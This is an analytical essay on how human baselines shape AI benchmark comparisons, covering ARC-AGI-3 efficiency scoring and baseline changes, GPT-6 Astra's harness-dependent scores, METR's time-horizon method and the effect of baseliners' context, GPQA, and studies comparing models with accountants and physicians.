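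### From actions to a score

The foundation calls its metric Relative Human Action Efficiency. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or run a program to plan ahead, without adding to its total. The technical report describes this as an "opinionated decision" to use one number to represent time, computing power, data and risk.

The scoring documentation from ARC Prize starts with single levels. For each level that the AI completes, divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI took, then square the result:

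level score = (human baseline ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes as many actions as the baseline scores 100%. One that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent scores zero on any level it does not complete.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 47%. An agent that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

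According to the technical report, the squaring is meant to penalise brute force. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. The idea comes from a robot navigation measure that rewards a robot for arriving and for taking a short route. momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, objects that the metric lowers scores for below-human performance so severely that it is informative mainly for systems already close to human level.

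The objection has some merit, because very different performances can produce the same low score. An agent scores 5% if it finishes every level with about four and a half times as many actions as the baseline, but also if it matches people on a few early levels and then gets stuck. Readers also need the number of completed levels to tell these cases apart.

To save money, the foundation also planned to stop an agent on any level where it had used five times as many actions as people needed. Completing a level after that point would score less than 4%, so stopping the agent has little effect on its score for that level. But players have to complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 can't score on any later level. People had a time limit instead of an action limit.

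The metric barely distinguishes between agents that perform above human level. An agent reaches the maximum score of 1.15 when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and an agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline gets the same score.

### The choice of reference player

Because the ratio is squared, the score depends heavily on whose actions form the baseline. Suppose ten people try a level and seven complete it, in 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, 25 and 40 actions. An AI agent then completes it in 20.

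| Reference player | Baseline in actions | Score for an agent that takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 8 | 16% |
| Median of the seven who finished | 14 | 49% |
| Median of all ten, with the three who failed ranked last | 25 | 115% (the maximum) |

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, its baseline was the second-best player's performance. According to the technical report, this excluded the top player as an outlier but kept the standard high. Critics thought it odd to call this baseline "human-level", since most people in the study would not have met it.

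In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on each level. It explained that at least one level involved luck, because an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. With a very strict baseline, one such choice could dominate a player's score. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% for the game.

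ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect on AI was small partly because models at the time could complete very few levels, and an incomplete level scores zero against any baseline. It was also small because the two rules often pick the same person. The median is the second-best person when three people complete a level, and when only two do, the scoring rules take the slower one, who is also the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, which has the greatest weight, so the change made no difference to that level.

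The new baseline is also stricter than a median of all players would be, because it includes only people who completed the level. Across the public games, 42% of attempts finished the game, so the median finisher on a typical last level did better than roughly four out of five people who started. ARC Prize says the new baseline "reflects more typical human play". It does compared with the old baseline, and it comes close to typical play on the first level, which nearly everyone completes.

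### Solved by someone, or by most people

At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that the leading AI models scored below 1%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures are not on the same scale. The AI figure is an efficiency score, while the 100% means that at least two people finished each game, which was the foundation's condition for including a game.

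In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players succeeded. One game with a low success rate had far more players than the others, but giving each game equal weight only raises the overall rate to 45%.

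This may be a poor guide to how many people could have finished the games. Unsuccessful attempts in the whole study had a median length of 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before the time limit. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so leaving a hard game to look for an easier one was a sensible way to earn more. However, the public games are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones, which the foundation uses to score AI systems, so the success rate on those could well be lower.

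Some failures depended on a single idea. In one public game, two of the 11 players never got past the second level, while most of those who did went on to finish. ARC Prize takes this as a sign that the game is hard to get into rather than hard overall. Lacking one piece of background could therefore reduce a player's score from full to near zero.

OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the same efficiency metric that ARC Prize applies to models. momom2's rougher estimate is 40 to 80%. Both are critics of the scoring, and OpenAI sells models being scored, but neither estimate is surprising, since fewer than half of the attempts finished the game. A fair summary of the launch results would have been that the models scored below 1% and the average person about 50%, which is still a very large gap.

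A game can count as "solvable by people" even if most people can't solve it. If ten people try a game that only one person in ten can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is about 26%, so about one in four such games would pass. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, so some of the hardest games in the final set may have passed partly because of who happened to test them.

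The foundation's earlier benchmarks led to the same confusion. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The leaderboard listed human scores of 98% for the first and 100% for the second. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, shows that these scores measure different things, so they aren't evidence that the newer puzzles are slightly easier. The 98% is one person's score on 100 private tasks. The 100% means that, for every task, at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried it solved at least part of it.

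By the post's calculation from the foundation's chart, an average of 4.8 people solved each task in the set used to score AI systems, which puts average human performance at 53% or lower. Other sources give higher averages. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives 60% for "typical humans off the street", and the foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives 75%, which the forum post attributes to a large number of easier practice tasks. The post also notes that ARC Prize seems elsewhere to describe the 407 participants as STEM professionals, so it isn't certain how typical they were.

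| Tasks | Did anyone solve them? | How did people do on average? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | At least one of ten crowdworkers solved 99% of tasks | 64% correct |
| ARC-AGI-2, set used to score AI | At least two people solved every task, at least in part | 53% correct or lower |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | At least two people finished every game | 42% of attempts finished the game |

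When AI systems passed 53% on ARC-AGI-2, they had overtaken the average participant, but the leaderboard made them look only about halfway to human level. The forum post suggests two reasons why the human average was so low. Some puzzles may have several reasonable answers, so even a perfect solver would have to guess which one the designers intended. Others may need an idea that occurs only to some people. If most puzzles were ambiguous in this way, no system could score much above 50%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the 2026 competition's private ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, and the winner scored 91.25%. Ambiguity can therefore explain only a small part of the low human average, unless the systems had learned the designers' habits.

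### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly exhausted ARC-AGI-3, a test that AI systems had previously failed. It scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, on the private games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher score, which news reports put next to the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted, Sol had used the harness in which Astra scored 62.7%, so that is the score to compare with Sol's 7.8%.

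The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In that harness, the model chooses what to write in its visible notes and carries them from one move to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The choice of harness can affect the score more than reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

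OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. An earlier version discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A harness that keeps a model's reasoning between turns seems a closer match for a person at the testing centre than one that discards it, because every human participant could remember what they were thinking two moves ago. Chollet argued at launch, according to The Decoder, that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI should not need special help. But keeping the reasoning gives the model no information about the games, so it is hard to see it as the kind of coaching he had in mind.

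Other forms of help are harder to defend in a comparison with people. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game, it built one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize says that its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and that the PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together. Even the notes in the standard harness gave Astra an aid that the participants lacked. The 99.9% result did not come from PRO-LONG.

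Astra's low action count is the more striking result. At its highest reasoning setting, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, while the 99.9% score came from a lower reasoning setting. The baseline is the median among people who completed each level, so this result is stronger than beating "the median tested human", as ARC Prize describes it.

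The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to separate people from AI for longer, because a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes a pattern similar to the foundation's finding in another agent, which completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. The agent matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, but its overall score was 59.4%, largely because of the levels it never finished.

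Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, and the participants earned the same whether their solutions were clumsy or efficient. Astra could think at length before each move without affecting its score. The comparison therefore does not show that Astra learns new games with half the experience that people need. A study that paid people for using few actions and gave them time to plan might produce a much stricter baseline.

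The participants and the models also differed in how much they could have practised. The participants had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game before their session. By the time Astra came out, 25 of the games had been public for about six months, and a developer could have trained a model on them or on thousands of imitations. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as plain numbers, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

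The foundation prepared for this by making private games that overlap little with the public ones in how they work. Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorised solutions, but it could still have benefited from practice with similar tasks, as in the effect Wang and Heckel measured. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can handle unseen games of this kind more efficiently than most untrained people, but it is unknown how much of that efficiency comes from practice.

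The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the success impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects trouble with open-ended tasks.

Newer models have not closed the gap between the harnesses. In the December 2026 results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard harness with 81.2%. The foundation could also test how much practice helps people, by having a new group practise on the 25 public games for a few days and then play the private ones. If they needed far fewer actions than the original participants, people might be able to gain much of Astra's advantage over first-time players in a few days.

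## Skilled outsiders and insiders

Anyone can attempt an ARC-AGI-3 game, but fixing a bug in a web framework requires programming skill. Evaluators therefore need participants with domain expertise for technical work, and must decide whether those participants should also know the project. The evaluation group METR, which timed engineers on four SWE-bench repairs, mostly uses low-context baseliners, meaning skilled people who have never seen the project, such as new contractors. It measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

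### From working times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks that take a person a second or two, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, to tasks that take a working day or more. In one eight-hour task, the test-taker has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

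The baseliners had an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. They lacked context, such as a maintainer's memory of similar bugs or knowledge of whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair. METR's own staff timed the 66 shortest tasks, because the usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt.

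When several baseliners succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which for two people is the square root of the product. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the arithmetic mean would be 2.5 hours. A few very slow attempts can pull an arithmetic mean far up, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean better predicted models' success. In a later note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR estimates that arithmetic means would make the measured task lengths about 25% longer on average.

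METR then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so the model should succeed half the time when t equals h. For a model with a 2-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2, the curve predicts success on 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 65% at 1-hour tasks and 35% at 4-hour tasks. Predicted success is 80% for tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and that ratio is typical of the models in the paper.

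Real results are less orderly than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do what someone who already knows the project could do in a day.

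### Five issues from METR's own code

The 2025 paper includes a small experiment on how much difference knowing the project makes. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's internal code repositories. In one, a program had crashed because it could not save a graph. Another contained two unrelated requests, so they split it, making six tasks in total.

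The repository's maintainers had resolved the issues as part of their normal jobs. METR also gave issues to outside contractors from its pool of baseliners and to three models. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as is, 0.75 if it had only minor flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if the whole approach was wrong.

| Piece of work | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
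|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | about 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first request | 235 min | not reported | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second request | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slightly different version | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | not reported | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

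The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio comes from issue 8, where the contractor's solution still needed changes, so the ratio for finished work would have been higher.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A rough calculation shows how far apart the two predictions are. It covers the four tasks with both contractor and maintainer times, and uses the curve above with each model's published horizon and a β of 0.6 throughout.

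| Model | Time horizon | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The scores include partial credit, so they aren't strictly success rates, but the contractors' times clearly predict them better. The averages hide a lot of variation, since o1 did well on two of the four tasks and scored 0 on the others. Issue 11 only required adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in just over an hour and a half, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts.

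Context also affected people's ability to judge the work. When different maintainers graded the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%. For contractors, the figure was 50 to 60%, even though they spent more than twice as long on each solution.

Four timed comparisons from one repository show that insiders can have a very large advantage on short jobs, but they can't establish how large it usually is. A newcomer might find a well-documented open-source project much easier than a research group's internal code. The paper also gives only one contractor's time for each task, so it is hard to tell a slow contractor from one who lacked context.

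### Converting contractors' time into insiders' time

Dividing a horizon by 5 or 18 may seem to convert it into insiders' time. A 10-hour horizon would then equal between 33 minutes and 2 hours of a maintainer's work. Witkin makes a similar argument in *Against the METR graph*. If a task takes a baseliner five hours but would take an engineer with more relevant expertise only one, he says, the five-hour figure exaggerates how well a model could substitute for engineers.

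This correction is probably in the right direction. METR says that its figures likely overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals have much more context in their daily work. The size of the correction is much less certain. In the four timed comparisons, the contractors took 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences are more alike than the ratios are, which suggests that each contractor may have needed about 80 minutes to learn the codebase, whatever the task. If so, a maintainer would need 6 hours 40 minutes for a job that takes a contractor 8 hours, whereas dividing the contractor's time by 5 or 18 gives 96 or 27 minutes.

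METR's SWE-bench repairs fit the same pattern. METR's engineers averaged 33 minutes on the four quick repairs, which Kwa and colleagues count as about 4 minutes each. They averaged 132 minutes on two repairs in the one-to-four-hour group, which count as 120 minutes each. The ratio fell from about eight to 1.1 as the work got longer, so a ratio from five-minute jobs is a poor guide to day-long ones. Ten tasks are too few to prove that the extra time is fixed, however, and missing context could add more time on a long project, for instance if a newcomer chose a design that the maintainers had already tried and abandoned.

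The five issues also differ from METR's benchmark tasks, which are designed to need little context and have no maintainers who could have an advantage on them. Baseliners still lost time on these tasks that a specialist might have saved. After watching recordings of 50 attempts, METR estimated that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25 to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

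That overhead may help explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). They re-estimated how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If the person spent most of a ten-minute task reading instructions, its length is a poor measure of how hard the work was.

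Dividing the horizon also produces a comparison between a person who knows the project and a model that does not. In the 2025 experiment, contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one asked what DVC, a program for managing data, was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase. Information about the project might therefore help a model much more or much less than it helps a contractor.

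Another test in the paper shows that a change that makes a task take longer for people can make it easier for a model. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the test-taker which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the report's name exactly as the question gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

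### Onboarding

People do not remain outsiders for long. Kwa and colleagues note that a newly hired junior software engineer often needs weeks of onboarding before contributing any economic value. This is one reason they treat a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone. New employees become useful at around that point, so a system that could handle month-long tasks might be able to build up context as they do.

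The human comparison therefore changes with the amount of work. If a contractor spends 80 minutes learning a codebase and then fixes 20 bugs in it at a maintainer's speed of five minutes each, she finishes in 3 hours, while the maintainer needs 1 hour 40 minutes. Including the learning time, she takes 17 times as long as the maintainer on the first bug but only 1.8 times as long on the whole batch. A real newcomer would take longer to reach the maintainer's speed, but the time spent learning the project would still be spread over all her later work.

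A model that works on 20 bugs with no record of the previous ones starts each bug like a contractor on her first day. If the model can keep notes, or if the maintainers give it theirs, comparing it with a first-day contractor is unfair to the contractor. She should get the same notes or time to learn the project.

Much of what an employee learns during onboarding is written down, including the code, the history of changes, old bug reports and design documents. A model can read these much faster than a new employee. Other knowledge exists only in people's heads, such as why the team dropped a feature or which customer will complain if a report arrives late. An employer deciding whether to replace an insider with a model should count this missing knowledge against the model, because the lack of it would affect the business. To compare ability, evaluators would do better to give both sides background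 on the project. They could give a model the project's history and the maintainers' notes, then compare it with contractors who had spent a month on the project. The 2025 experiment did not include such a test.

### How the choice of baseliner changes the results

Even among outsiders, a task's measured length depends on who does it. A METR researcher who co-wrote the paper accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than its baseliners. Using them would have shortened the measured task lengths and lowered every model's horizon. But Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so a more typical sample would have raised the horizons.

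METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates the length of a task, which lowers the horizons. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded. Suppose a third person tries the task that took others 1 and 4 hours, and gives up after 6. Counting her as needing at least 6 hours raises the geometric mean from 2 hours to at least 2.9.

METR left out failed attempts because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of relevant expertise. Its payments also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

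*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that evaluators should use these failures anyway. It compares a model's success rate at each task length with the baseliners' rate instead of a fixed 50%. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, while its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. This method holds people and models to the same standard. But if a baseliner quit because another task paid better, her failure reveals little about whether she could have finished, and the method still credits the model with outperforming her.

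*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by a pseudonymous forum writer, tested several of these choices. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a model with a reported horizon of 5 hours would have a true horizon of about 2.2 or 11.5 hours.

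The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally scales every horizon by the same factor. This changes when models reach a given horizon but not how quickly horizons grow.

Such an error could come from METR's recruitment or payments, which Witkin also criticises. METR found its engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and it got about three successful attempts per task. It paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin argues that they could therefore earn more by working slowly. He is right that a few people from one professional network do not represent humans in general. His point about pay is weaker. If another task was available, engineers earned no more per hour by dragging out the current one than by moving on, and METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. As Kwa and colleagues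 describe them, the payments gave people a reason to leave a task too soon.

Witkin also objected that METR's confidence intervals left out the uncertainty in the human times, which he expected to be enormous. The reanalysis included it, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Random errors on individual tasks probably mostly cancel out, but a bias shared by all the baseliners would not.

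### Errors that grow with task length

An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have used stronger baseliners on harder tasks, which is plausible because METR tries to match people with suitable tasks. Suppose a task listed at 8 hours would have taken 16 for someone only as strong as the baseliners on the 1-hour tasks. If models advance from the 1-hour tasks to this one in a year, METR's figures show three doublings, or one every four months. With baseliners of equal strength, the same progress would be four doublings, or one every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data to do so.

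Witkin suspects an error in the opposite direction. He thinks METR's sample has too few specialists, who might finish the long tasks much sooner but could save almost no time on the very short ones. If he is right, METR overestimates both the length of the long tasks and how fast horizons have grown. Both arguments are reasonable, and only new baselines from comparable people on short and long tasks could show which effect is larger.

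The author at METR replies that the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that varies with task length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and misjudging the longest tasks by a factor of two adds or removes only one. But there may have been only three doublings last year, so adding or removing one would greatly change an estimate of how fast models improved that year. The author acknowledges a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

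In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number expected to take a person at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). With the new set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The confidence intervals overlap, and METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

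By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She points out that there were few very long tasks and that METR had more often guessed how long those tasks take humans. Opus 4.6 had also nearly saturated the benchmark, which made its horizon harder to estimate.

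### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

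Human baselines for very long tasks are expensive. If METR wanted two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work even if nobody failed. Estimating how long the tasks take is less expensive, but the estimator has to imagine a particular worker. A METR researcher who pictures a colleague doing the task might arrive at a much shorter time than one who pictures a new contractor.

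In the update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model can do badly at designing evaluations and still have a long time horizon. METR measures time horizons on jobs it could give to a contractor, with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. A useful evaluation has to suit METR's needs, and its researchers know which tests they already have, which ideas have failed and what their colleagues are trying to measure. The models may have lacked this context, or they may have had poor judgement about what makes a good evaluation. Designs from skilled outsiders would help show which explanation is right. If METR's researchers rejected all of those too, missing context would be the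 more likely problem.

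## Specialists and levels of expertise

METR's contractors knew their field but not the project. In tests of specialist knowledge, participants vary in how well they know the field itself, and evaluators call very different people experts.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much specialist training improves scores. The researchers hired people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry to write multiple-choice questions with four options. Each question was then answered by two other specialists in the same field and by three people with similar training in a different field, who could search the web for as long as they liked but could not ask an AI model. These outsiders spent more than half an hour on a typical question. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, while guessing would give 25%. The specialists'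 score rises to 74% if errors they recognised as clear mistakes after seeing the answer are excluded.

GPT-4, the best model Rein and colleagues tested, scored 39% on GPQA, close to the outsiders' score. By late 2025, Google and OpenAI were reporting scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because it leaves little room to tell the leading models apart.

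The Diamond subset also shows how the choice of questions can distort a baseline. It consists mostly of questions that both specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. The original specialists score about 81% on it and the original outsiders about 22%, which is worse than guessing, because their own answers were used to select the questions. When OpenAI gave the subset to a new group of people with doctorates, they scored about 70%. Xu and colleagues' online participants did better than the original outsiders, who were scientists with a search engine, but this doesn't mean that the participants knew more, because nobody had removed the questions they could answer.

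Rein and colleagues defined a specialist by academic training. Other evaluators look for a professional licence, current practice, or research experience in the question's exact subfield, and some count whoever scored highest as the specialist. One person rarely meets all of these standards. A retired professor of virology has the credentials but may not know this year's methods, and a doctoral student who runs one laboratory technique every day may understand it better than her supervisor. A newcomer and the head of a firm can also hold the same licence.

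### Licensed accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers and sells benchmarks and data, tested 12 certified public accountants (licensed US accountants). They worked through four scenarios in which a company closes its books at the end of a month. In each, they had to find the right figures in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

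The accountants averaged about 37%, and individual results ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

Barton's headline is that AI now outperforms junior accountants, but the web page's title says that models "Outscore CPAs", a group that includes senior accountants. Even "junior" is debatable, since the participants averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, and the participants' score was closer to the junior estimate. If the mid-level estimate was also right, the model would have beaten mid-level accountants too, but Mercor did not test them.

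With so few participants and such a wide spread of scores, the average score depends heavily on who took part. Replacing one participant who averaged 0% with one who averaged 90% would raise the mean of a group of 12 by 7.5 points.

The structure of the tasks probably exaggerates differences in skill. Mercor simplified them from an existing benchmark meant to defeat AI models. The benchmark's designers hid requirements in the files, and these requirements build on one another, so a single missed number can spoil much of the table. Suppose a total depends on ten figures. An accountant who gets each figure right 95% of the time will get the total right about 60% of the time, while one who gets each figure right 90% of the time will get the total right only about 35% of the time.

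The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked with the company whose books they were closing. Barton acknowledges that these conditions made the tasks harder and that the study left out much of the job, such as dealing with clients. He says the tasks happened to test searching files and following detailed instructions, the things models do best.

Barton concludes that the most valuable benchmarks will increasingly contain work that no single person could do, and that some already take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor sells that kind of expert labour, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the result. This is no reason to doubt the scores, and Barton himself gives caveats that weaken his headline. With those caveats, the scores support the narrower claim that a model is more accurate than accountants with a few years' experience at one kind of detailed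 file work.

### Physicians outside their specialty

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used more experienced people but gave them cases that doctors like them would normally refer to someone else. The study turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The test-taker reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings, and another model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the correct one to lead to the same treatment.

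The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 most recent cases and diagnosed 19.9% correctly on average. In its most accurate configuration, Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 85.5% of the full set of cases correctly. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the company's announcement, called the physicians "experts" and said that the system's rate was more than four times theirs.

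The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and they often need several specialists. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer, for example, sends the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and they ask whether evaluators should compare AI with an individual physician or with a whole hospital team. The announcement also says that no single physician could cover all the cases, but its headline comparison is still with individual generalists.

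The physicians also worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI models. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that these are core resources of modern medicine and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. King and Nori had already defended the restriction as making the comparison with "raw human performance" fair. Nori and colleagues defend it on more practical grounds, since the cases are online and a physician with a search engine could have looked up the answer.

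The practical reason is a good one, but it does not justify taking away every other resource. Microsoft could have given the doctors an offline textbook and a specialist to call. The argument about raw performance is weaker, because a model learns much of the medical literature in training and keeps that advantage without a search engine. A closed-book test is fair for comparing recall, but a hospital would want to know how accurate its doctors are when they can look things up.

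The objection that the study tested too few physicians matters less. The physicians made 764 diagnoses in total, and the best physician got 41% right, while GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, got 49.3%. Testing more generalists under the same conditions would very probably have produced a similar gap. The study cannot show how specialists would have done, or how the same generalists would have done with their usual resources.

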